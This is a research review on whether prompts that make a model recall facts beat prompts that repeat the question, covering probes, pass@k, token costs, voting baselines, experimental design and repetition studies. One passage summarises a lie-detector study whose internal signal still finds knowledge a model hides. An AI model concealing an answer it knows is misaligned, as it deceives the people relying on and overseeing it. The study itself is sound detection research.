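All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The figure is 7.2% when counting only answers that the model had less than a 1% chance of generating. Repeating such a question is a poor way to get the answer. Something in the context probably has to change, and a recall prompt tries to change it.

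The researchers also used the probe to choose an answer from the 1,000 samples. This raised average accuracy from 21.2%, when the model gave its single preferred answer, to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when they added the correct answer to samples that lacked it, but this again tests recognition rather than recall. The probe can show that a model distinguishes "Volvo Buses" from "BMW", but not that any prompt would make it write "Volvo Buses".

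### A challenge to hidden knowledge

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. An internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

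The model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" scored 0.89 on the same scale. "Yes" was more probable than "no" in every case, but the gap was generally wider when the conclusion was valid. When the researchers moved the cut-off between the two answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities almost disappeared.

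A misplaced cut-off can't directly explain the Volvo result, because ranking the candidates for one question doesn't require a cut-off. Another of their findings is more worrying for studies of open-ended answers. When the models wrote their own conclusions, simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the probes did, or better. A probe may therefore respond partly to how an answer looks, although a short name has fewer such features than a written conclusion.

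Some internal signals seem to track what a model has learned. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used internal states to identify which of several candidate answers a model recognised as correct. Across eight models, the method scored 70% to 87% on known items and 28% to 40% on unknown ones, where chance was 25%. The signal stayed strong when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell to the level for unknown items after researchers removed that knowledge.

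### Counting a success in any of several attempts

Most people can't inspect a model's internal states, but anyone can ask it the same question several times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer has the same probability p of being right, and the answers are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a set of samples. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They generate n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for one question is

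pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right twice. For k = 1, the estimate is 2%. For k = 10, it is

1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 19.1%.

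For k = 50, the estimate is about 75%. Putting the observed 2% into the first formula would give 18.3% for k = 10 instead of 19.1%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. It solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. A programmer can run tests to find which of 100 programs works, but someone who asks for the tenth King of Nepal ten times gets several names and may have no way to tell which is right. They therefore describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" pick the best sample. Pass@k is better suited to measuring what a model might do than how useful its answers are.

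*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats pass@k with a large k as a measure of the boundary of a model's ability. Gekhman and colleagues later applied this measure to factual recall, with up to 100 samples per question. Turning on reasoning raised pass@k throughout that range, often by more at high k, so it produced correct answers that 100 direct attempts had missed.

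### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get an answer right by chance. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found a similar effect on a set of probability problems that had only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, a model that was usually wrong got every problem right at least once, for a pass@k of 100%. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of questions on which the model has any chance of success.

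Dragoi and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with *Cover@τ*, the share of questions for which at least a proportion τ of a model's samples are correct. If one model is right half the time on every question, and another is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. On pass@10, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. On Cover@τ with τ set to 80%, the first scores zero and the second 50%. Which model has more latent ability therefore depends on how often it must answer a question correctly for that question to count.

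Yue and colleagues read a model's working to check whether its rare correct answers came from valid reasoning. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for five of six harder competition problems. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that models without this kind of reinforcement learning frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated their pass@k.

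This check is hard to apply to facts, because a name given without working looks the same whether the model knew it or guessed it. It is more useful to consider how many plausible answers there are, since that affects how likely a guess is to be right. Spouses and authors are hard to guess, and for most questions in *Inside-Out*, 1,000 samples were not enough to find the right one. *Inside-Out* still suggests that some correct samples may have been guesses, because the probe often failed to pick them out.

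A moderate k limits the problem. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting results over a range of k, because a change to a model can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at high k.

A prompt can also increase one kind of success while reducing the other. When Calderon and colleagues asked the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models answered more questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, but answered fewer correctly nearly every time. Both numbers rose for most of the models trained to think.

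## What a fair comparison at equal token cost requires

Two researchers can both compare prompts at equal token budgets and still run different experiments. Suppose a question is 40 tokens long. Showing it five more times gives the model 200 extra tokens to read. A recall prompt might instead have the model write 200 tokens of facts, plus add a short instruction that the sums below leave out. Both prompts then add the same total number of tokens.

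Reading a token also takes about as much arithmetic as generating one. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard rule that a model with N weights performs about 2N operations to generate a token. For a model with 10 billion weights, 200 tokens therefore need about 4 trillion operations, whether the model reads or generates them. Attention adds some more, depending on the length of the text.

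Output tokens cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At 200 extra tokens per question, a thousand questions would cost an additional $1.60 with a rereading prompt, which adds copies of the question to the input, and $8 with a recall prompt, which has the model write out facts as output.

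The waiting time differs far more. Ye and colleagues timed Gemma 3 4B on prompts that averaged 1,107 tokens. The model took 69 milliseconds to read a whole prompt and 33 milliseconds to write each token. At that speed, writing 200 tokens of recalled facts takes about 6.5 seconds, while reading the five extra copies should add less than 0.07 seconds.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass, so it fetches its weights from memory once for the whole prompt. When it writes, it runs in full and fetches the weights again for every token. The time needed to read a long prompt usually depends on the arithmetic. For very short prompts it depends more on memory, according to *SPAD* (2025), a study of hardware for language models. A few more copies of a short question may therefore take almost no extra time. Leviathan and colleagues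 measured no increase in response times when they repeated prompts, except for very long requests to Claude models.

| Measure | Five more copies of the question | 200 tokens of recalled facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total extra tokens | 200 | 200 |
| Extra tokens generated | 0 | 200 |
| Extra arithmetic, model with 10 billion weights | about 4 trillion operations | about 4 trillion operations |
| Extra price per 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $8.00 |
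| Extra waiting time, Gemma 3 4B | under 0.07 seconds | about 6.5 seconds |

The better prompt can depend on which measure is used. For example, a model might answer 55% of questions correctly when it reads each one six times and 60% when it recalls facts first, so recall wins at equal total tokens. At equal price, rereading six times leaves money to spare. A 26th copy of the question would probably add little, but if answers are ten tokens long, the same budget buys about eight separate answers to a question shown twice. Rereading would then win at equal price if the most common of the eight answers were right 62% of the time.

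*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) recommends total tokens as the most complete measure, and noted that many companies charged the same for input and output. The two largest American laboratories now charge five times as much for output as for input on their main models, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. Total tokens still track the amount of computation, so they are a reasonable choice for studying what a model can do. Researchers should also report input and output tokens separately so that readers can work out the price and the time.

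### More text or more steps

Two prompts that use equal arithmetic can still allow different computations, because some calculations have to happen in sequence. A model has a fixed number of layers; two of the models that Ye and colleagues used have 26 and 36. At each token, a layer works on the results of the layer below, for that token and the ones before it. If a calculation needs a hundred steps that each depend on the last, 36 layers may be too few. Repeating the question lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't add layers. When the model writes a token, however, that token goes back in at the bottom layer and the next pass can build on a finished result, so writing 200 tokens allows 200 further passes in sequence.

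Following five cups through a long series of swaps is a calculation of this kind. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long series if it has to answer at once and computes with limited precision. If it first writes T tokens, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The researchers also trained small models on such tasks, and those with few layers failed unless they wrote out intermediate steps.

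*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results for models that answer immediately place them within the problem class TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length if their gates can take majority votes as well as compute "and", "or" and "not". A model that can write as much as it needs before answering can imitate any computer program.

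Lengthening the input doesn't remove the limit set by a model's fixed depth. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why for *filler tokens*, which are irrelevant tokens, such as dots, placed before the answer. For a text of n tokens, a circuit of fixed depth can do everything the model does, and its size grows as a power of n. If the amount of filler also grows as a power of n, so does the size of the circuit, and its depth stays the same. The same reasoning covers repeated questions, which Pfau and colleagues mention as a possible filler. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that with enough padding, models of fixed depth can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the added computation as "wider", whereas tokens the model writes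 make it deeper.

These theorems describe what some choice of weights could compute as problems grow without limit, so they don't predict what a trained model does with 200 tokens. A short chain of written tokens may also add little. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds gains when the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the problem, but not when it grows only with the logarithm of that length. It is also unclear how often recalling a fact takes many sequential steps. Counting through nine kings might, but naming a book's author probably doesn't. On questions that don't need many steps, the benefit of a recall prompt would have to come mostly from the content of the recalled text.

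### Written text and supplied text

An ordinary language model would do just as well if someone handed it the same facts instead of having it write them. In Li and colleagues' formal definition, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the weights and on the tokens in their order, not on who wrote them. The model therefore draws its answer from the same p(y | x, z) whether it writes the facts z after the question x or someone supplies them there.

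The extra sequential steps don't change this. The model uses them to work out which tokens to write, and they affect the answer only through that text. The model can recompute any internal results it stored while writing by reading the text.

A recall prompt is still useful because it produces the recalled text when nobody already has it. But since its benefit must come from that text, researchers can study the text separately. They can delete a fact, correct an error or replace the text with dots, and see whether the answer changes.

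The argument holds only if the tokens and their positions are identical, and ordinary software often breaks this condition. Chat systems wrap each message in markers that show whether the user or the model wrote it. Facts from the user therefore appear among different tokens than facts the model wrote, and training may have taught the model to treat the two differently. Rounding also means that a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. If the software adds in a different order when the model reads than when it writes, the model could pick a different token when two are almost equally likely.

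Reasoning modes cause a bigger problem. A model may do better with reasoning on because it saw more examples of that mode in training, which Gekhman and colleagues call "ON/OFF bias". To control for it, they left reasoning on and replaced the trace with "Let me think", written either once or repeatedly to match the length of the original trace. Both conditions used the same mode and neither contained any facts, so a difference between them had to come from length.

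Ye and colleagues built models for which the argument fails by design. These models carry results from deep layers at one token back to shallower layers at the next. In the fast version, this feedback runs only while the model is writing, so a written token affects the answer differently from the same token in a prompt. Applying the feedback to the prompt too makes the two equivalent again, but the model then has to read one token at a time, and reading an average prompt took 35 seconds instead of 0.07.

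### When voting gets the same budget

*Self-consistency*, or voting, means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It is a useful baseline for any prompt that makes an exchange longer, because the extra tokens could be used for voting instead.

Wang and colleagues compared voting among a model's answers with more elaborate methods, such as debates between copies of a model and prompts that ask for a plan before the answer. They allowed up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. On five datasets, voting usually matched or beat the other methods. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, voting over answers that began with a plan did better than ordinary voting. On a number puzzle, GPT-4 did much better with *Tree of Thoughts*, a method that searches through partial solutions, than with voting, while the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse.

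Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error. Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) repeated the comparison with seven methods, three small Qwen models and two mathematics tests of 150 questions each. The earlier study had set one limit for every method, but Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method generated and compared the method with voting that used the same number. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse.

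One of the ten shows how much the baseline matters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem in a competition mathematics test, then chose one as the best. Its choices were correct 46.7% of the time, compared with 44.1% for a single sampled solution. Voting, which takes the most common answer, scored 54.8% with the same number of tokens, and 58.0% when Mirzaei applied it to the same eight solutions.

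Mirzaei's main analysis counted only generated tokens. Picking the best solution also requires reading all eight again, so counting input tokens as well widened the method's deficit. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the same test, the deficit grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

The method in Mirzaei's study that most resembles a recall prompt asks the model to write a plan before solving the problem. In the four settings that included it, its score never differed reliably from that of an ordinary solution using about as many tokens. But neither study tested a recall prompt or a rereading prompt, and most of the questions were mathematical.

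Voting may be a weaker baseline on obscure facts. Wang and colleagues model each question as having a fixed probability p of a correct answer. As the number of votes grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if p is above one half and wrong if p is below it. With five votes, the majority is right 68% of the time when p is 60%, but only 32% of the time when p is 40%. On open-ended questions, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, but it still has to be the most common. Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW" on the Volvo B58 question, so voting would only have made the mistake more certain. A recall prompt might change the probabilities of the answers themselves.

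### Six conditions on the same questions

Existing studies supply most of the parts for a direct test of the two prompts. It would have six conditions, or *arms*. For a 40-token question, with 200 tokens of recalled facts and answers of ten tokens, they look like this:

| Arm | What happens before the final answer | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | The model reads the question once | none |
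| Repeated question | It reads the question six times | 200 read |
| Self-recalled facts | It reads the question and writes down relevant facts | 200 written |
| Supplied facts | It reads the question and the facts it wrote in the recall arm | 200 read |
| Filler | It reads the question and a row of dots | 200 read |
| Vote | It answers the question in five separate runs, and the most common answer counts | 160 read, 40 written |

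The main comparison is between the repeated question and the self-recalled facts. If either does no better than filler, its content isn't helping. The supplied facts should do about as well as the self-recalled ones, and a clear gap would point to message markers or another of the practical exceptions. Comparing each prompt with the vote tests whether the prompt is worth its tokens. The vote also depends more than any other arm on how the budget is set. It gets five answers at equal total tokens, as in the table, but would get 12 at equal Fable 5.2 prices and 21 if only generated tokens counted.

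The recall arm has to run first, because the length of the model's output isn't known in advance. Researchers can then match the other arms to that length for each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their repeated phrase. Whole copies of a question rarely add up to exactly that length, so the repeated-question arm may match it only on average.

Recalled text sometimes contains the answer. This is fair when comparing the two prompts, since the model wrote the text unaided. But to find out whether related facts help, researchers need a second version of the supplied facts with the answer removed. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that linked the question to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. They also removed restatements of the question, which would have mixed some rereading into the test of recall.

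The questions should come from two kinds of task. In the first, everything the model needs is in the prompt and the difficulty is in reading it, as when a list of fifty names is followed by a request for the 25th. Pfau and colleagues built a purer example, a puzzle in which only the last token reveals how to decode the numbers before it. These tasks should use invented names and numbers so that the model has no stored knowledge that would help. The second kind should be short questions about facts that the model has stored but often fails to produce, which Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts can identify. The researchers should use separate runs for choosing questions and for scoring. Models fail some questions by chance, so if the same run both selects the questions and serves as the direct arm, every other arm will look better than it is.

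A fair comparison also requires equal effort to find a good wording for each type of prompt. If a team tries twenty recall prompts and one rereading prompt, part of any lead for recall will come from the search. A simple rule is to try the same number of wordings for each type, choose the best of each on practice questions, and leave it unchanged for the test. Mirzaei fixed every setting in advance, because tuning on the test questions would have required their answers. That avoids cheating, but some methods may perform below their best.

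A prompt can also fail without anyone noticing. One of Mirzaei's methods, Reflexion, prompts a model to check its answer and try again if it marks the answer wrong. The smallest model marked its first answer right on every question, so it never tried again. A model could likewise respond to a recall prompt by answering at once, which would make the recall arm a second direct arm, so researchers have to check that it wrote facts first. They also need to use a model with its built-in reasoning turned off and keep the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) the same in every arm. In Mirzaei's study, some methods ran at zero and voting ran at 0.7, which needed a separate check.

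### How many questions

The model should answer the same questions in every arm. A question it gets right with both prompts, or wrong with both, doesn't help distinguish the prompts. The McNemar test, which Leviathan and colleagues used, therefore uses only the questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other.

Suppose exactly one of the two prompts gives the right answer on 15% of questions, and recall's true accuracy is 3 percentage points higher. Then only recall is right on 9% of questions, and only rereading is right on 6%. Score each question as 1 if only recall is right, −1 if only rereading is right, and 0 otherwise. The scores have a mean of 0.03 and a variance of 0.15 − 0.03², or about 0.149, so their standard deviation is about 0.386. With n questions, the standard error of the mean is 0.386/√n.

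To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors. (This is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) Therefore

n ≈ (2.8 × 0.386 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,300.

In a typical sample of that size, the model would answer 117 questions correctly only with the recall prompt and 78 only with the rereading prompt. Testing both prompts on the same questions keeps the sample much smaller. If each prompt had its own set of questions and accuracy was around 60%, the study would need about 4,100 questions per prompt.

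By this standard, most published comparisons are small. Mirzaei's typical standard error, with 150 questions, was 2.6 points, and the paper states that the design can identify differences of five or six points. But a true difference of five points would reach significance only about half the time, and a difference would have to be about seven points to be detected 80% of the time. Mirzaei's error margins also cover only the choice of questions. Running each question several times would let researchers measure the variation between runs too.

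Six arms make 15 possible pairs, and with so many comparisons, one may look significant by chance. The researchers can name recall versus rereading as the main comparison before they start, and apply a correction such as Holm's, which Mirzaei used, to the rest. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in any one of the 15 pairs, even at the strictest threshold, they need nearly 2,400 questions.

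The two kinds of task need these numbers separately, because opposite results could cancel out in a pooled average.

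## Experiments that repeat the question

Researchers have already tested the repeated-question arm of that six-arm design on dozens of models, nearly always comparing it with a direct answer. The results vary a lot, mostly depending on what the prompt contains and in what order.

### What the second copy adds

One of the multiple-choice questions Leviathan and colleagues used is about which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound. The first option is "oxygen and nitrogen in air". If the prompt lists the options before the question, the model processes that option before anything in the text indicates that mixtures matter, and it doesn't process the option again after reaching the question.

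If the prompt consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the internal state that the model computes at token i is

hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ),

where f stands for everything the layers do. At the same token in a second copy, the internal state is

hₙ₊ᵢ = f(x₁, …, xₙ, x₁, …, xᵢ).

Even an early token in the second copy of the prompt has the whole prompt among its inputs. The model can therefore process "oxygen and nitrogen in air" as a candidate mixture when it reads the phrase again.

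Repeating the question can help even though the model starts to answer only after it has read the whole prompt. When it answers, it works from the internal states it computed while reading. If the states for the options contain nothing about the question, the model has to match options to question in a single step at the end.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when a passage comes after the question about it. They gave 21 open models, with up to nine billion parameters, reading tests in which each item has a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is about what they scored with no passage.

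Unfamiliarity with the passage-last order doesn't explain the accuracy gap well, since five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Nor does forgetting the options, since the models could still reproduce them 95% of the time. Ok and Lee then tested the mechanism directly by copying the internal states for the options from the passage-first order into the passage-last one, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised it by 8.2 points, a little over half of the gap. The gap was only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, a family of models that lets every token in the prompt draw on every other.

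These interventions supply what the attention maps of Xu and colleagues could not, which is evidence that access to later words changes the answers.

### The first tests, on models now obsolete

Xu and colleagues tested their "Read the question again" prompt on its own and with "Let's think step by step". They used 14 datasets: seven of arithmetic word problems, five of commonsense or science questions, and two of symbolic puzzles, such as working out whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips.

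The study reports 112 experiments, which matches 14 datasets times two OpenAI models times four versions of the prompt. These give 56 comparisons between reading the question once and reading it twice. Reading twice did better in 47 and worse in nine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one of the models, text-davinci-003, on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Read once | Read twice | Read once, step by step | Read twice, step by step |
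| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 24.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 31.3 | 42.3 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
| Coin flips | 49.8 | 52.4 | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several facts) | 59.7 | 59.9 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 72.0 | 75.7 | 73.2 | 76.0 |
| CSQA (commonsense, multiple choice) | 74.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

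The two middle columns are close to the comparison this report needs, because they show results for rereading and writing on the same questions. Writing scored far higher on arithmetic and coin flips. Rereading scored higher on the two multiple-choice tests, and on CSQA the step-by-step instruction made the model worse. But the token budgets were far from equal, since a worked solution is usually longer than one more copy of the question. A step-by-step solution also differs from a list of recalled facts. StrategyQA may be the most relevant row, because its questions require the model to combine several facts that the prompt doesn't give. Writing raised the score on that test by eight points, while rereading added almost nothing.

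The other model, an early version of ChatGPT, was less consistent. Without the step-by-step instruction, rereading lowered its score on seven of the 14 datasets, including a fall from 63.8% to 59.5% on algebra problems. Xu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was trained on some of these datasets along with worked solutions, since it wrote out its reasoning without being asked. They suspect that the extra words interfered with this behavior, but they didn't test the explanation.

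Scores on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then declined. With many copies, the models sometimes began to repeat the question instead of answering it. The phrase between the copies also seemed to help. When ChatGPT worked step by step, it scored 78.8% with one copy, 79.4% with two plain copies and 80.6% with the phrase between them. The highest and lowest scores differ by 24 of the 1,319 problems, which is too few to tell the three prompts apart with one run of each.

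Voting helped much more than rereading. ChatGPT scored 85.8% when it read the question once and its final answer was the most common of ten step-by-step answers. Reading the question twice and voting raised this to 86.9%, a small but statistically significant difference, so rereading added something that voting did not. Both methods required ten answers per question.

These models are outdated. Text-davinci-003 solved a fifth of a set of school problems when it answered directly, and it is unclear how well its gains predict those of models that solve the same problems easily.

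### Forty-seven wins in seventy tests

Leviathan and colleagues repeated the entire prompt, including any options and instructions, usually with nothing between the copies. Their seven models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They ran each model on ten tests: three multiple-choice exams in two versions each (with the question before or after the options), two mathematics exams, and two list tasks they built themselves.

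A result counted as a win or a loss when the McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.1. By that rule, repetition won 47 of the 70 tests and lost none. If repetition had no effect, about seven tests would be significant by chance, roughly half of them losses.

Two of the tasks used lists of names. In one, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of fifty. In the other, it had to find the name directly between two given names in a list of forty, where the same few names kept recurring. All seven models improved strongly on both tasks when the prompt was repeated. The most dramatic result in this literature came from one small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy on the first task rose from 21.3% with one copy of the prompt to 97.3% with two. A third copy often improved results much further on these tasks but made little difference on most of the ordinary exams.

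The total of 47 wins somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition. Fourteen of the 70 tests were list tasks designed to show that repetition helps, and another 21 put the options before the question. Half of the tests therefore used an order that models handle badly in a single reading. Even if repetition had won all 35 of those, the other 12 wins would have come from mathematics problems or from multiple-choice questions in the normal order, so the effect isn't confined to prompts with a difficult order.

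The gains depend on repeating the prompt, not just on lengthening the input. When Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with a string of full stops of the same length and told the models to ignore it, accuracy did not improve.

The pattern across tests fits the mechanism. In the list of fifty names, the internal state at the 25th name can't mark it as the one to copy until the second pass. When a question comes before its options, each option can already draw on the question, so a second copy only adds the question's ability to draw on the options. The gains were smaller on these question-first versions.

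Some models also benefit less than others. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, found that repeating the prompt helped a GPT model that was not reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

### When the model reasons first

Leviathan and colleagues also ran 28 tests in which they asked the models to think step by step. Repetition improved results in five, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in 22. They had expected this, since models that reason often restate the question anyway. Every token of the reasoning can also draw on the whole prompt.

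*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found the same decline with a different model, Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised the model's average score on five text benchmarks by 3.1 points when it was told to answer directly, and by 0.7 points when it was allowed to reason first.

Reasoning also makes up for a bad order. In Ok and Lee's experiments, step-by-step prompts narrowed the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but this needed a different scoring method, under which the models did worse in both orders. Their result for Gemini 3 Flash is cleaner. With its built-in thinking off, the model lost 11.8 points when the passage came last, but only 2.0 with a step-by-step prompt. So for text, a model that reasons seems to get most of the benefit of rereading without a second copy.

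The results are different for images. Zhang and colleagues repeated both the image and the question about it on 12 benchmarks. The average score rose by up to 1.7 points for all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They directly compared answers with and without reasoning on one model, which gained 1.3 points when it had to answer immediately and 1.4 when it could reason. They argue that a model can restate the question in its reasoning, but needs a second copy of the image to form a new view of it that takes the question into account.

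Part of the gain from repeating the question may come from the extra computation that a longer prompt allows, at least in some models. When Zhang and colleagues put a blank white image between two copies of the question, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 1.6 points higher on reasoning tasks than with the two copies alone, while another model gained almost nothing.

### Repeating only part of the prompt

Unlike some other studies, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no effect from repeating the question. It tested five models on prompts containing one, three or five copies of each question. It used 500 questions from each of three datasets in four settings, for a total of 90,000 prompts. A statistical test on the pooled results showed no difference between one, three and five copies (p = 0.70).

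In their main setting, they placed a passage before the question and repeated only the question. Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy was 73.7% with one copy of the question and 73.5% with five. The mechanism predicts roughly this result, because the first copy of the question already follows the passage and can draw on it, while the passage, which the model processed before the question, is never repeated.

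Access to later words doesn't guarantee a better answer. In a variant of the experiment, Shaier and colleagues put the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could read the passage with the question in mind. This should have helped, but the average was 73.1%. The reading may have been too easy. With the passage in front of them, the models answered 90% to 99% of the questions in one dataset correctly, which left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that the words of a well-written passage, unlike a bare list of names, are usually clear without the question.

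Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, asked which tokens are worth repeating. They scored each token by its surprisal,

−log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is high when the model finds the token hard to predict from the text before it. In "What's the 25th name?", for instance, "25th" probably scores higher than "name". They trained a small add-on network to spot the most surprising 15% of tokens and appended those after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens".

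| Prompt, Qwen2.5-3B | Average prompt length in tokens | Average score on seven benchmarks | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 236 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| One copy plus selected tokens | 280 | 68.3 | 63.2 |
| Two copies | 471 | 68.5 | 60.3 |

Repeating only the selected tokens kept nearly all of the average gain with about a fifth of the added length. On one benchmark, repeating random or highly predictable tokens helped much less, which again suggests that the content of the repeated text matters more than its length. Full repetition lowered MMLU scores, including Gemma 4 E4B's, which fell from 74.0% to 72.9%. So the lack of losses in Leviathan and colleagues' tests doesn't generalize to every model and exam.

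If 45 selected tokens give most of the benefit of rereading, a fair comparison is with a recall prompt that has the model write roughly 45 tokens, which is enough for a few facts but not for a long list. Selection reduces the arithmetic less than it reduces the number of tokens, because the model has to process part of the prompt before the add-on can choose which tokens to repeat. By Widjaja and colleagues' figures, the selected tokens needed 59% of the extra arithmetic of a full second copy.

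### When the answer is not in the prompt

In most of these experiments, the prompt contained the answer or everything needed to work it out. Shaier and colleagues also ran a closed-book setting, in which the prompt contained only the question and the model had to answer from its weights. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy averaged 39.6% with one copy of the question, 40.3% with three and 40.5% with five. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy never changed by more than a point.

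The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on HotpotQA rose from 24% with one copy of the question to 28% with three and 30% with five. Shaier and colleagues treat this as noise, but their pooled test covers all models and settings at once, so it could easily miss an effect in one small model. A gain of about 30 questions out of 500 would pass a McNemar test at the 5% level unless more than about 230 answers had changed between right and wrong, which is unlikely. However, this gain is the largest of many differences, so it may be partly luck. Repetition may also have made the model's answers longer, which would raise its score even if it were no better at answering, because an answer counted as right if it contained the expected words anywhere.

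Several of the exams in the other studies also test knowledge without supplying a passage. With two copies of the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 47.5% to 51.0% on medical exam questions and from 79.8% to 82.8% on school science, but its MMLU score fell. These tests are multiple-choice, so the model has to pick the right answer from the options rather than produce it unaided. A second copy may help it compare the options. Rereading could therefore raise the score without helping the model produce any fact it would otherwise miss.

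Even a clear gain in accuracy on open questions wouldn't by itself show whether repeating the question improves reading or recall. The model might have misread the question the first time and understood it the second. Or the second copy might help the model recall the answer, by letting it connect "10th King" with Nepal several tokens sooner. None of these experiments singled out encoded facts, those that a model can complete in their original passage, so we don't know how many such facts a repeated question would recover.

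The effects of repetition are better understood when it adds a claim. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had already answered and followed each with a statement asserting a different answer, repeating the statement up to 1,000 times. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions that included some from SimpleQA. Some answers changed almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never.

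A simplified case shows why more repetition doesn't always change a model's answer. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. If the question and each copy of the claim received equal weight, N copies would have a share of N/(N + 1), which is 50% for one copy, 91% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Later copies therefore hardly change the internal state. Hu and colleagues proved, for an idealised model with unlimited context, that the state at the answer approaches a limit that depends on the question. Enough copies will change the answer if the asserted answer is more probable than the original one at that limit, but no number will change it permanently if the asserted answer is less probable. An estimate of the limit correctly predicted the effect of 1,000 repetitions in 80% of cases where the claim replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and in 82% where it did the opposite.

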